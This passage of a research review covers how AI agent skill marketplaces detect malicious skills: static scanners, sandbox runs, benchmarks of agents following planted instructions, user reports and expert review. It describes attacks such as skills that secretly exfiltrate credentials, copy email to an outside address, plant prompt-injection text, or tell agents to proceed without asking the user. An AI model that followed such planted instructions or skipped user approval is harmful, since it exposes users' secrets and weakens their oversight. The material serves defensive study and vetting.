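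Chen and colleagues scanned the main text of 138,133 published skills and flagged 1.75% of them. When they inspected the highest-scoring skills, most were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and programs for testing defences. A high score from static analysis is therefore a reason to read the skill, but weak evidence of malice by itself.

### Instructions not to ask the user

Some instructions are risky without being attacks. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied text that reduces a person's control over the agent, such as "proceed without asking the user". They examined 1.53 million English-language skills on GitHub and estimated that 5.8% contain at least one such instruction. About 70% of these instructions apply in all circumstances. Most seem to be there for convenience, but they also keep the agent from checking with the user before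 it acts on a misunderstood request or on text planted by an attacker.

The researchers tested skill-scanner and SkillSpector on 400 passages, of which 61 loosened control in this way. They counted a passage as flagged if the scanner reported a finding of at least medium severity in it.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner, rules only | 2% | 14% |
| skill-scanner with GPT-5.4 | 15% | 39% |
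| SkillSpector, rules only | 21% | 21% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 with the researchers' own definitions | 61% | 71% |

Between 13% and 29% of the scanners' flags fell on instructions that increase the user's control, the opposite of what they should flag. For example, one SkillSpector rule matched "do not auto-approve". Looking at whole skills doesn't help either, since SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged 90% of the skills whose labelled passage loosened control, but also 79% of those whose passage tightened it.

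Sanko and Tian conclude that the limiting factor is the question the model has to answer, which fits what Yang and colleagues found when they revised skill-vetter's prompt. However, the comparison is biased towards GPT-5.4 with the researchers' definitions, because the same definitions determined the correct answers. The researchers also selected the passages with a list of phrases that finds only about a third of such instructions, so a search of complete skills would catch well below 61% of them.

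It's unclear whether a malware scanner should flag instructions to proceed without the user's permission. In one skill Yang and colleagues examined, a scanner flagged the line "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" as an attempt to avoid permission checks. They counted the flag as a mistake because the line only moves a task along, but it would probably count as correct under Sanko and Tian's definitions. A company that wants people to approve what its agents do should check for these instructions separately and send them for review, without treating the skill as malicious.

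### Flaws that appear only when skills are combined

All the tests so far examine one skill at a time, but people install several. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backup skill that copies passwords and keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author that uploads recent files from the same folder. Each has a legitimate purpose. But if an agent reads a web page with planted instructions to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, the user's keys become public.

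Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner for such cases. It first maps how the skills could pass information to each other, such as when one writes a file that another reads. A language model then suggests connections that exist only in the written instructions. The scanner applies seven rules to find dangerous paths in the map, such as one from a skill that reads sensitive data to a skill that sends data out. A second model check keeps a finding only if it can quote evidence for every step.

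The test used the model Kimi K3 on 668 risky and 657 safe sets of skills. SkillsGuard is a scanner released with an earlier study of combined skills. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 99.6% | 1.4% |
| SkillsGuard, fixed patterns | 82.5% | 10.8% |
| SkillsGuard with a language model, most sensitive setting | 99.3% | 32.6% |
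| Language model reading the whole set | 98.4% | 55.1% |

These are the best figures in any of the studies, but they are probably too good to expect in practice. The team tested its own scanner, and the scanner's rules look for the same kinds of interaction that the benchmark contains. In a separate experiment on 267 of the risky sets, average recall over five runs was 95.4%. The comparison with a plain language model still shows that a model reading all the skills together readily produces possible misuses, but needs evidence of an actual connection between the skills to rule most of them out.

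The researchers also checked 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. They found only two dangerous combinations, involving four skills that their scanner had passed when it checked each one alone. One pair could let text hidden in an old conversation trigger an unauthorized Slack message. When they tested this attack, GPT-5.2-Codex followed the planted instruction in 2 of 12 runs and GLM-5 in 7 of 12.

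None of the four skills was malicious, so a marketplace would have no reason to remove any of them, and it doesn't know what else a user has installed. The natural place for this check is on the user's own computer, or in a company's list of approved skills, each time someone adds a new skill.

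## Running a skill in isolation to see what it does

In a sandbox run, an operator installs a skill in an isolated environment, gives an agent a task that calls for it, and records what the agent does. The operator can then judge the skill by its effects as well as its text. This is most useful when an attacker has made a skill look harmless. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that disguised malicious skills got past every file-reading scanner in most attempts.

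### The steps of a run

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a procedure for OpenClaw skills. The steps below apply it to an invented example, the CSV-summary skill.

1. Choose a task. A language model reads the skill and lists its purpose, the tools it may use and the sensitive data it could reach. The model then writes an ordinary user request that should lead the agent through the riskiest part. For the CSV skill, this could be a request to summarize a customer table.
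2. Plant the data. A skill that steals passwords has nothing to steal in an empty sandbox, so the operator adds fake credentials and any files the task needs. The customer table could include an invented name that appears nowhere else, which would make it easy to recognize in outgoing traffic.
3. Run the agent with only this skill enabled. If the skill needs an outside account, Lan and Xiao supply a fake program, such as a stand-in for a Gmail command that records what the agent tries to do with it.
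4. Record the activity. The log covers the agent's messages, its tool calls, the files it reads and writes, network requests, changes to its memory, errors and refusals. *The Devil Wears Markdown* also logs which processes start and what they ask of the operating system.
5. Check that the run worked. If a missing file or permission stopped it, a model proposes a repair and the sandbox tries again, up to a fixed limit. Without this check, a crash can look like a clean result.
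6. Give a verdict. Lan and Xiao use four: harmless, harmful and executed, harmful but blocked, and uncertain.

This procedure caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged four of 50 harmless ones. When Lan and Xiao removed its store of known attack patterns and lessons from earlier runs, recall fell from 88% to 82% and the false-positive rate doubled from 8% to 16%. The test is small, and the malicious skills came from attack benchmarks, so these rates may not hold in a marketplace.

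### What counts as harm

If a skill sent the customer table to an outside address, the log would look much like that of a tax-form checker uploading a file to a service the user chose. The operator therefore needs to write a rule before the run about which data may go where.

The rule also has to cover attacks that the agent refuses to carry out. Lan and Xiao tested a skill called report-brief-sync, which supposedly tidies up reports. The agent read its scripts, found code that would send the agent's login file to a remote address, and declined to run them. Lan and Xiao counted the skill as malicious, which seems right, but the evidence came from reading the code, so in cases like this a sandbox run works much like a language-model audit.

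*The Devil Wears Markdown* gives more weight to observed behaviour than to stated intentions. Its sandbox agent, Claude Opus 4.8, has instructions to skip dangerous actions and report what it skipped. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The program multiplies this by 0.45 if the only evidence is a remark by the agent, by 0.70 if the pattern traces back to an instruction in the skill's files, and by 1.00 if the behaviour occurred. Some types of evidence also have upper or lower limits. The total is

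*S* = min(100, *e*₁ + 0.1 × (*e*₂ + *e*₃ + …) + *B*),

where *e*₁ is the highest adjusted score, the other *e* terms are the remaining scores, and *B* is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence. For example, a medium-severity behaviour that occurred (70) and a low-severity instruction that the agent didn't carry out (28) give 72.8 before any bonus. The researchers haven't tested how sensitive the results are to these weights.

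A language model makes the final decision. To measure what the sandbox record contributes, the researchers gave the same model different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence | Recall | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 68% | 21 of 60 |
| Contents and static analysis | 35% | 3 of 60 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 79% | 5 of 60 |
| All three | 85% | 5 of 60 |

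The sandbox record raised recall by 11 percentage points and removed about three-quarters of the false alarms. Static findings alone made the model flag too little, but they helped when it also had the sandbox record.

### How SkillDetonate follows data

SkillDetonate, the system in Ji and colleagues' paper, bases its verdict on what happens at the operating-system level, not on the agent's assessment of the skill. The researchers ran it with the open-source agent OpenCode and a DeepSeek model.

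When the agent or a script tries to open a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, SkillDetonate returns a marker such as "#data1" in place of the contents. It then follows the marked data in three ways:

- Across files and processes. If a program reads marked data, SkillDetonate treats every file the program writes afterwards as marked too. This works even if the program compresses or encrypts the data, because the system tracks which program touched which file and doesn't need to recognize the contents.
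- Within a program. It tracks individual values, for instance when a script encodes a password and then sends it.
- Through the agent's own text. The agent has seen only the marker, so if "#data1" later appears in a command or message, that text must draw on the sensitive file.

For example, the agent might read an SSH key, copy the marker "#data1" into a notes file, and run a script that compresses the notes and uploads them. The upload contains neither the key nor a readable marker, but SkillDetonate can still trace it back to the key.

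A skill can also write new instructions while it runs. When a new instruction file appears in the skill's folder, SkillDetonate passes it to the agent in the same session so that the agent carries out those instructions too. A scanner that reads only the skill's original files would miss them.

Two policies define harm. The confidentiality policy forbids sending marked data to any address outside an approved list. The integrity policy allows the skill to write only to approved folders and forbids it from installing or running programs from untrusted sources. Evilweather, the weather skill that adds an SSH key to the computer's approved keys, would presumably break the integrity policy.

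Operators need to define these lists carefully. SkillDetonate would catch the CSV skill's upload only if the operator had classified the table as sensitive and hadn't approved the address. A harmless skill that installs a tool from an unlisted site could also trigger a false alarm.

### How well SkillDetonate works

Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a benchmark of constructed attacks. They used 150 attacks in their original form and two disguised forms, leaving out attacks that rely on deceiving the user. SkillDetonate caught an average of 96.7% of attacks across the three forms and flagged 2% of the harmless skills. Adding a fourth set, disguised with another team's method, lowered the average to 94.8%.

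The 2% false-positive rate comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, which apparently covered only 50 skills in three versions each. The paper gives no such rate for ordinary marketplace skills, which may be more varied.

Average detection fell to 87.3% on real malicious skills, which came from Guo and colleagues' very repetitive marketplace collection. Ji and colleagues also used only 622 of its 703 skills, because the other 81 had no effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. A marketplace would receive those skills too, and if all 81 counted as misses, detection would be about 77%.

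SkillDetonate is most useful for disguised skills. It caught 87.6% of the undisguised real malicious skills, not much more than the 84.1% that the same agent and model caught when simply asked whether each skill was malicious. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6%.

The researchers removed the parts one at a time to measure what each contributes. Without data tracking, detection on SkillJect barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%. Many harmless skills read a sensitive file or use the network, and tracking establishes whether the two are connected. Without the step that runs newly written instructions, detection of attacks whose instructions appear only during the run fell from 95% to 30%.

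If 0.3% of skills in a marketplace were malicious, a recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of 2% would give a precision of about 12%. That is one malicious skill in every eight or nine flagged, compared with one in 23 for the best scanner in Yang and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two systems were tested on different skills.

### What agents do with malicious skills

A sandbox run can provide evidence only if the agent reaches the attack. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often that happens. It has 91 tasks in which an ordinary request leads an agent to use a malicious skill, and 50 similar tasks with harmless skills. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers built the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills.

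The team first scanned the files. The best outside scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious skills, and VirusTotal flagged none. A language-model judge using a prompt the team wrote flagged 80, but the team had also designed most of the attacks.

The researchers then ran the tasks in a sandbox, with harmless substitutes for real victims and secrets. Some models had only basic tools, while others worked through a full agent program such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The table gives some of the results. "Neither" includes attacks that the agent never reached and runs with no clear evidence.

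| Model and agent program | Attack succeeded | Blocked or refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku, basic tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, basic tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| Kimi K2.6, basic tools | 75 | 5 | 11 |

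The agents often completed the user's task and treated the harmful step as a normal part of the work. Attacks succeeded most often when they resembled ordinary setup, such as changing a configuration or connecting a service.

A low number of successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean a model is careful. With basic tools, Claude Haiku blocked only one attack, while 27 succeeded and 56 runs were inconclusive. In Claude Code, it got much further into the tasks, and 72 attacks succeeded.

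A successful attack and a refusal are both useful evidence for vetting a skill. Claude Sonnet produced one or the other in 89 of 91 runs with Claude Code but in only 47 with basic tools, so the results can depend heavily on the agent program. A real sandbox would probably do worse than these counts suggest, because Zhuang and colleagues had specified in advance what a successful attack would look like, while a marketplace has to recognize attacks it doesn't know about.

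### Confirming a suspicion by running the skill

Another option is to run only the skills that a scanner has already flagged. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, June 2026) presents SkillVetBench, a benchmark for this approach with 78 skills labelled malicious and 22 harmless ones. A language model first reads and rates each skill. A sandbox then runs the flagged skills, and a verdict can rise from suspicious to malicious only if the log contains concrete evidence of harm.

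The reading stage flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. Execution raised only six to malicious, but the sandbox didn't necessarily miss the other 72, because a skill also needed a flag from a marketplace scanner before it was run. VirusTotal and ClawScan, the two scanners the researchers name, together flagged at most 44 of the 78. The main sandbox agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model.

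In one case study, a run strengthened suspicions about a skill called update, whose stated purpose is to check for new versions of installed skills. Both scanners had already rated it suspicious. When the researchers ran it with Claude Sonnet and asked a routine question about versions, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program and failed only because it lacked administrator rights.

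Hossain and colleagues also gave the agent hostile requests, but the results are less convincing as evidence of malice. In one session with xiaohongshu_mcp, a skill for a Chinese social network, the agent overwrote the skill's instructions with text from the tester and scheduled ten recurring jobs. This shows that someone could misuse the skill, but not that its author meant to harm the person who installs it. Reviewers checking for malice should therefore rely on ordinary requests and report the results of hostile ones separately.

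The logs can also be wrong. The program needed for a skill called browser-use was missing, yet the logs recorded all ten of its tasks as successful.

### What a run can miss

A single session exercises only a small part of what a skill can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,309 skills from skillsmp.com and ClawHub. The researchers ran all but three of them, mostly once. Half the skills could lead an agent to use shell commands, but the researchers observed shell use for only 518, about one in twelve of all the skills. They also found a group of skills with a set-up script that permanently changes the agent's configuration. None of the skills' other files mentioned the script, so the agent never ran it. An operator can catch some of what a session misses by running every bundled script separately.

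Even the observed actions may not come from the skill. Pandey and colleagues added control runs for a smaller group, and shell use appeared in every control run, so it was not evidence about the skill. Repeating the same task without the skill is a simple way to avoid wrongly attributing actions to it.

The result also depends on the agent and its model. In most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was no harmful behaviour to detect. A user's agent might follow the same instruction. An operator should test skills with the agent its users have and with a second one that follows instructions more readily, and should count refusals as findings.

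Delayed behaviour is harder to catch because every run has to end. *The Devil Wears Markdown* limited each run to 300 seconds, and SkillDetonate limited each to 900. A run of either length would miss a skill that waits for the user's monthly invoices. A longer run with a simulated calendar might help, but no run can simulate every condition a skill might wait for.

A test run can also miss behavior that depends on something outside the skill's folder. Some attacks in Ji and colleagues' test did nothing because a server was offline or the sandbox lacked an account. A server can also send users different files from the ones it sent during the test. Of the 2,871 skills Pandey and colleagues found that depend on other software, 99% didn't specify an exact version for at least one component. The operator should save everything the skill downloads during the run, because an approval covers only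 those files.

### What a run costs and when to use one

SkillDetonate took 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill on average. The scanner A.I.G takes a similar time to explore a skill's files but uses far more tokens. Running SkillDetonate once on all 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot would take about 119 days on one machine, or 29 hours on 100 machines. The human work is probably a larger burden, because someone has to build realistic accounts and services and review the false positives, which at a rate of 2% would be around 1,350 harmless skills.

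A large marketplace could afford one basic run per skill, but repeated runs with tailored tasks are better reserved for skills that could do serious damage:

- skills that combine access to private data with a way to send it out, even if they contain no code
- skills that download programs, change the agent's settings or run in the background
- skills that a scanner has flagged for behaviour a run could confirm
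- skills that a company plans to install for many employees.

In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 628 skills (10%) could access private data, were exposed to untrusted content and could send data out. If the share were the same across ClawHub, running SkillDetonate three times on each such skill would take about 36 days on one machine. The real share may differ because the sample left out the most and least popular skills.

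About half the skills in the sample scored zero for exposure, and many of these were style guides and reference material. Most of the zero-scoring skills don't need to be run in isolation. But Pandey and colleagues had a language model assign the scores by reading the files, so a disguised skill could score low. An operator who filters skills by these scores should also run a random sample of the ones excluded.

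## What community and expert reviewers catch

No published study appears to have tested how many malicious skills people catch when reading a mix of malicious and harmless ones. The evidence on human review is indirect and consists mainly of counts of user reactions to skills, one study's record of how often its two reviewers agreed, and older experiments with other kinds of software.

"Human review" can also mean very different things. Someone might call a skill community-reviewed because 300 people starred it, or because one volunteer read every file.

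| Kind of scrutiny | What the person sees | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Stars and downloads | Often only the skill's name and page | Someone liked or fetched the skill |
| Abuse report | Whatever prompted the complaint, such as an odd installation step | A user objected, rightly or wrongly |
| Volunteer review for a shared list | The files in a proposed addition | A maintainer accepted that version |
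| Expert inspection | All the files, and sometimes scanner findings and a sandbox log | A trained person judged the skill against written criteria |

### Stars, comments and downloads

Most skills on ClawHub get no visible reaction from users. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, collected data on all 65,175 skills listed there on 22 June 2026 and found that 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. Only 1,119 (1.72%) had comments. This may be partly because the skills were new, since the number of listings had nearly doubled in three months.

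Skill pages displayed those few comments at first, but by the June count ClawHub had removed the text and left only the number of comments. A later user might never have seen a warning posted in March. OpenClaw nevertheless includes comments, stars and downloads, "where shown", among the things to check before installing a skill.

The lack of attention matters more because most skills appear to use privileged access. Xiong and Zhang searched the skills' text for signs of 12 kinds of such access, such as running shell commands, reading credentials or deleting files. Of the 64,324 skills their program could read, 85.06% showed at least one sign and 25.25% showed four or more. Signs of shell commands appeared in 58% and network access in 57%.

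These figures overstate how many skills use such access. The program looks for patterns such as web addresses and words related to credentials, so a link to a manual could count as a sign of network access. Xiong and Zhang haven't checked its matches against human judgement. The 85% is best read as the share of skills with something for a reviewer to ask about.

Skills without stars or comments were about as likely to show signs of privileged access (84.34%) as skills in general. Skills with comments showed slightly more signs on average, 2.9 compared with 2.3. So users don't seem to overlook powerful skills more than others, but they leave feedback on very few skills of any kind.

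Even a skill with many stars may never have been inspected, because users can star it without opening SKILL.md. Downloads are even weaker evidence of review. The less popular half of ClawHub's skills averaged about 360 downloads, although most skills had no stars or comments. Some of those downloads may have come from automated programs, and people who download a skill don't necessarily read it.

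Xiong and Zhang also tested whether skills with more downloads were more likely to remain on ClawHub three weeks later. Across all the June skills, they were. But among skills created by 20 March, after adjusting for age, those with more downloads had lower odds of remaining. Skills disappear for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about malice, but it is a good reason not to use downloads as a measure of trustworthiness.

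Attackers can also build up installs before they add anything harmful. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that security researchers at Zenity Labs found on skills.sh. The attackers copied existing skills, waited for people to install the copies, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but that total can count the same user several times, and many of the installs may have been of the earlier, harmless version.

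### Abuse reports

A report is stronger evidence than a low star count because the user has noticed something specific. When ClawHub introduced reporting in February 2026, it let any signed-in user report a skill, with a limit of 20 active reports per user. It automatically hid skills with "more than 3 unique reports", according to documentation quoted by The Hacker News, so four users had to report a skill before it was hidden.

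If a single report were enough to hide a skill, anyone could hide a competitor's. But if it takes four, a malicious skill with few users may never collect enough.

The threshold also works poorly against bulk uploads. Hiding all 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit would have required 1,364 reports, from at least 69 users at 20 reports each. A moderator could have acted much faster by confirming one report and then checking what else that account had published, since a few accounts were responsible for most of ClawHavoc.

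ClawHub may have changed the threshold since then. The June 2026 version of OpenClaw's moderation rules doesn't include a number. OpenClaw asks users to report problems such as malicious listings, impersonation, undeclared credential requirements and suspicious installation instructions, but to report ordinary vulnerabilities in a skill's code to its publisher. Users who abuse the reporting system can lose their account privileges.

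SkillsMP and Tessl's *clawhub moderation* carry copies of the instructions for ClawHub's moderators. A moderator lists the open reports, confirms one and can then hide the skill, with a note explaining why. If a moderator later restores the skill, ClawHub keeps the scanner records for each version, so the next moderator can still see what the scanners found.

Neither OpenClaw nor anyone else appears to have published how many reports users make, how many are correct or how quickly moderators act. Xiong and Zhang found a visible moderation record on 35% of listings, but they don't say how many of those records began with a user's report. They found no listings marked as pending review, which could mean that moderators had no backlog or that ClawHub doesn't use that field.

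Studies of other marketplaces give a rough idea of the delay. Liu and colleagues say that the 157 skills they labelled malicious went undetected for three months on skills.rest and skillsmp.com. That is probably an upper limit for most of them, since the marketplaces were only about three months old. The operators removed 147 of the skills before the researchers submitted their paper and the other ten later. Neither site vetted its listings, so ClawHub may well catch malicious skills faster.

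Public disclosure doesn't guarantee quick removal either. In February, OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious software packages, described a campaign of more than 30 malicious skills. Some were still available when Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* appeared.

The main weakness of user reports is that they cover only what users notice. Someone who uses the CSV-summary skill, for example, has no obvious reason to complain. Reports are more likely to catch fake installation steps, impersonation and skills that visibly break something.

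A marketplace that wants to know whether its reporting system works should record the time from publication to the first report, the time from that report to a decision, the number of installs before that decision, and the share of reports that moderators confirm. If most confirmed cases come from outside researchers rather than users, the marketplace shouldn't count on reports as a routine check.

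### Volunteer review of shared lists

Some developers collect skills in a shared repository on GitHub, a site for hosting and reviewing code. To add a skill, a contributor opens a pull request, a proposal to change the repository's files. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reads the proposal and accepts or rejects it.

The maintainer sees much more of a skill than someone who gives it a star, but acceptance doesn't prove that they opened every link, ran the scripts or checked for malicious behaviour at all. They may have mainly checked whether the skill was useful and well written. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a test in which volunteers accepted a skill whose supposed Google documentation was on a website the testers controlled. This one case shows that volunteer review can fail, but not how often it does.

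Volunteer review probably works best when the maintainer has something to compare the skill with. Liu and colleagues found a nearly exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill. Someone had added three lines to the 484-line file, including an instruction to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files. A maintainer reading all 487 lines could easily miss the change, but a program that compares the copy with the original would show it immediately.

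GitHub highlights the lines changed in an update, so a maintainer can review a small update carefully in a few minutes. A new skill takes longer because every line is new. Maintainers can make reviews easier by asking contributors to name the existing skill they started from and to keep unrelated changes in separate proposals.

### How well expert reviewers agree

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed account of expert inspection. For each of the 762 skills flagged in their sandbox runs, two reviewers independently read the log, inspected the suspicious code and compared the skill's documentation with what it had done. Each then judged the skill malicious or benign and rated their confidence as uncertain, probable or definite. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers rated it at least probably malicious.

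The two reviewers agreed in 94.5% of cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. It's not clear which skills these figures cover. 94.5% agreement on 762 skills would leave about 42 disagreements, but the paper mentions only nine. In all nine, the reviewers needed more evidence, such as a network recording of credentials being sent out, before they could agree.

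Other reviewers have found the task harder. The two who checked skills for *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* agreed on only 238 of 359, or 66%. Liu and colleagues' reviewers may have agreed more often because they had sandbox logs to consult and only two categories to choose from. It may also have helped that they repeatedly saw the same attacker's template and, once they recognized it, could classify dozens of skills the same way.

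High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because two people who work from the same definition and evidence can easily make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues later confirmed only 95 of the 157 skills that these two reviewers had labelled malicious.

Experts also miss attacks that earlier screening doesn't pass on to them. To check for this, Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills that they hadn't confirmed as malicious. Eight (1.9%) were attacks that the sandbox had missed because they needed more than one session. At that rate, there would be around 80 missed attacks compared with 157 confirmed ones, which suggests that the whole process caught about two-thirds of the attacks.

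That estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out skills that the first filter classified as harmless. Another 93% of the sample contained what the researchers call dormant triggers, which the 60-second runs didn't activate, and they don't say how many of these were malicious. The two-thirds figure also describes the filter, the sandbox and the reviewers together, so it doesn't measure the reviewers' recall alone.

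Written criteria can make clear what a reviewer's flag means. In an audit of ClawHub's scanners, Xiong and Zhang had two annotators judge 180 ClawHub skills using a shared codebook. An annotator flags a skill only for a definite concern that deserves human review, such as a threat to the user's privacy or money. Sensitive access alone isn't enough. If the files can't be read or don't support a judgement, the annotator records "insufficient evidence".

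That codebook suits a first review, but it also flags skills that aren't malicious. A company that uses it then needs to ask whether each flagged skill's author seems to have meant to harm the user.

### What older studies suggest

The closest controlled evidence on human detection concerns vulnerabilities in ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues had 30 developers review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate.

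In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) summarize studies of real code reviews and conclude that developers can identify certain kinds of security problem, but reviews catch relatively few of them overall.

These results can't be converted into a detection rate for malicious skills. A vulnerability is usually an honest mistake in code, while most skills are plain text and a malicious author may be trying to mislead the reader. That could make attacks harder to find, but an instruction to paste an unknown command into the terminal is much easier to recognize than a subtle programming error. The studies suggest that one careful reader isn't enough, and that a company's most senior developer isn't necessarily its best reviewer.

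A 2020 experiment tested a marketplace's approval process directly. Cheng and colleagues, in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, submitted 234 skills that broke Amazon's rules for its Alexa voice assistant, and Amazon eventually certified all of them. (An Alexa skill is a voice application and has no connection with the SKILL.md format.)

The Alexa result is a reason to be cautious about approval badges, but it is weaker evidence about human reviewers. Outsiders couldn't see how much of the certification people carried out, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers had missed the violations or never looked for them. Many of the rules concerned content and privacy rather than attacks on the user's computer, and Amazon may have changed its process since then. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on a marketplace for agent skills.

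### A procedure for expert review

The steps below combine the criteria in these studies with the attacks researchers have found. The reviewer should save the exact version under review and read it on a computer without real credentials. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that some skills hide instructions from human readers, so the reviewer should open the raw files and also run a scanner.

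1. **Purpose.** Read the name and description, then write down in one sentence what the skill should do for its user. Compare everything else with that sentence. In 115 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues labelled malicious, the reviewers found behaviour they couldn't have inferred from the public description. A harmless name means nothing. One skill called math-calculator gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

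2. **Requested access.** List the files, credentials, tools and commands that the skill uses, including those in its scripts, and mark any that the purpose doesn't require. Then look for instructions that keep the user from noticing or approving an action. One email skill told the agent to copy every message to an outside address and not to mention it. An email skill obviously needs access to email, but it has no good reason to add a secret recipient.

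3. **Data destinations.** For every outside address, record what data the agent sends there, who runs the service and whether the user chose it. ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* makes a useful distinction here. It treats uploading files that the user selected to the service named in the skill as normal, but not sending data to unrelated destinations. A tax-form checker that uploads a form to the user's chosen service would pass this step. The CSV-summary skill would not, unless its author could explain why a local summary needs outside validation.

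4. **Installation steps.** Check everything that the skill asks the user or the agent to download, install or paste into a terminal. Find the official installation page through an independent search and compare the commands. Don't rely on a link in the skill, because an attacker could have written both the link and the page behind it. The fake prerequisites used in ClawHavoc should fail at this step even if the rest of the skill looks professional.

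5. **Outside content.** Open every web page, package and file that the agent is supposed to fetch, and confirm who controls each address. In the test skill that Hoppe examined, the text looked like sensible instructions for a new tool, and only the address was wrong. Save a copy of what you reviewed. If the agent has to follow instructions from a page that someone else can change, ask the author to put those instructions in the skill's folder, or reject the skill.

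6. **A second independent reader.** Have another person repeat the first five steps without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Approve the skill only if both find it acceptable. If they disagree, get more evidence, such as a sandbox run aimed at the disputed behaviour, before asking a third person to decide. A discussion without new evidence may only show which reviewer is more persuasive.

Each reviewer should answer "malicious", "not malicious" or "insufficient evidence", and note the file and line that led to the answer. "Insufficient evidence" should not count as approval. The decision whether to install a skill belongs in a separate field, because a skill can be unacceptable without being malicious, for example if it asks for far more access than it needs.

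For an ordinary text-only skill with no outside addresses, most of these steps will be short. Skills that download programs or handle credentials need the full procedure. A company that can't spare two readers for every skill would do better to reserve the second reader for those skills than to skip steps 3 to 5 for all of them.

Since no published detection rate exists, a company should measure its own reviewers. It can mix known malicious skills with harmless ones that are hard to judge, remove any labels and ask the reviewers to follow their usual procedure. The harmless skills are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every malicious one. If the reviewers catch 24 of 30 malicious skills, their detection rate for that kind of skill is probably between about 60% and 90%.

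## Combining several checks into one verdict

A marketplace that runs several checks needs a rule for turning their results into one verdict. Adding checks doesn't necessarily improve that verdict. In one audit of three ClawHub scanners, flagging every skill that at least one scanner flagged would have raised recall only from 61% to about 65%, but the false-positive rate from 19% to about 31%.

### Four rules and their formulas

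- Flag a skill if any check flags it. This catches the most malicious skills but keeps every check's false alarms.
- Flag a skill only if all checks flag it. This removes most false alarms, but a single miss is enough to let a malicious skill through.
- Flag a skill if a majority of the checks do. *FIBER* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, defines this as more than half the votes, so with 14 detectors a tie of seven to seven is not a flag. Weighted voting is a variant in which some checks count for more than others.
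- Let a judge decide. A person or a language model reads the evidence behind each result and can overrule the checks, as on ClawHub.

The first three rules have simple formulas if the checks make their errors independently. Independence has to hold among malicious skills and among harmless skills separately. Once we know that a skill is malicious, one scanner's result must tell us nothing more about what another scanner will do. For three checks with recalls *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, the combined recall is:

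| Rule | Combined recall |
|---|---|
| Any | 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃) |
| Majority | *r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₁*r*₃ + *r*₂*r*₃ − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₃ |
| All | *r*₁*r*₂*r*₃ |

The same formulas give the combined false-positive rate if you use each check's false-positive rate in place of its recall. There is no such formula for a judge, so its error rates have to be measured by testing.

Suppose three scanners each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Their combined results depend on how their errors overlap, so the table gives ranges from the lowest to the highest values these rates allow.

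| Rule | Recall if independent | Possible recall | False-positive rate if independent | Possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 99.2% | 80–100% | 27.1% | 10–30% |
| Majority | 89.6% | 70–100% | 2.8% | 0–15% |
| All | 51.2% | 40–80% | 0.1% | 0–10% |

Majority voting has higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than a single scanner if the scanners' errors are independent. But some patterns of overlap between their errors can make it worse on both measures, with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 15%.

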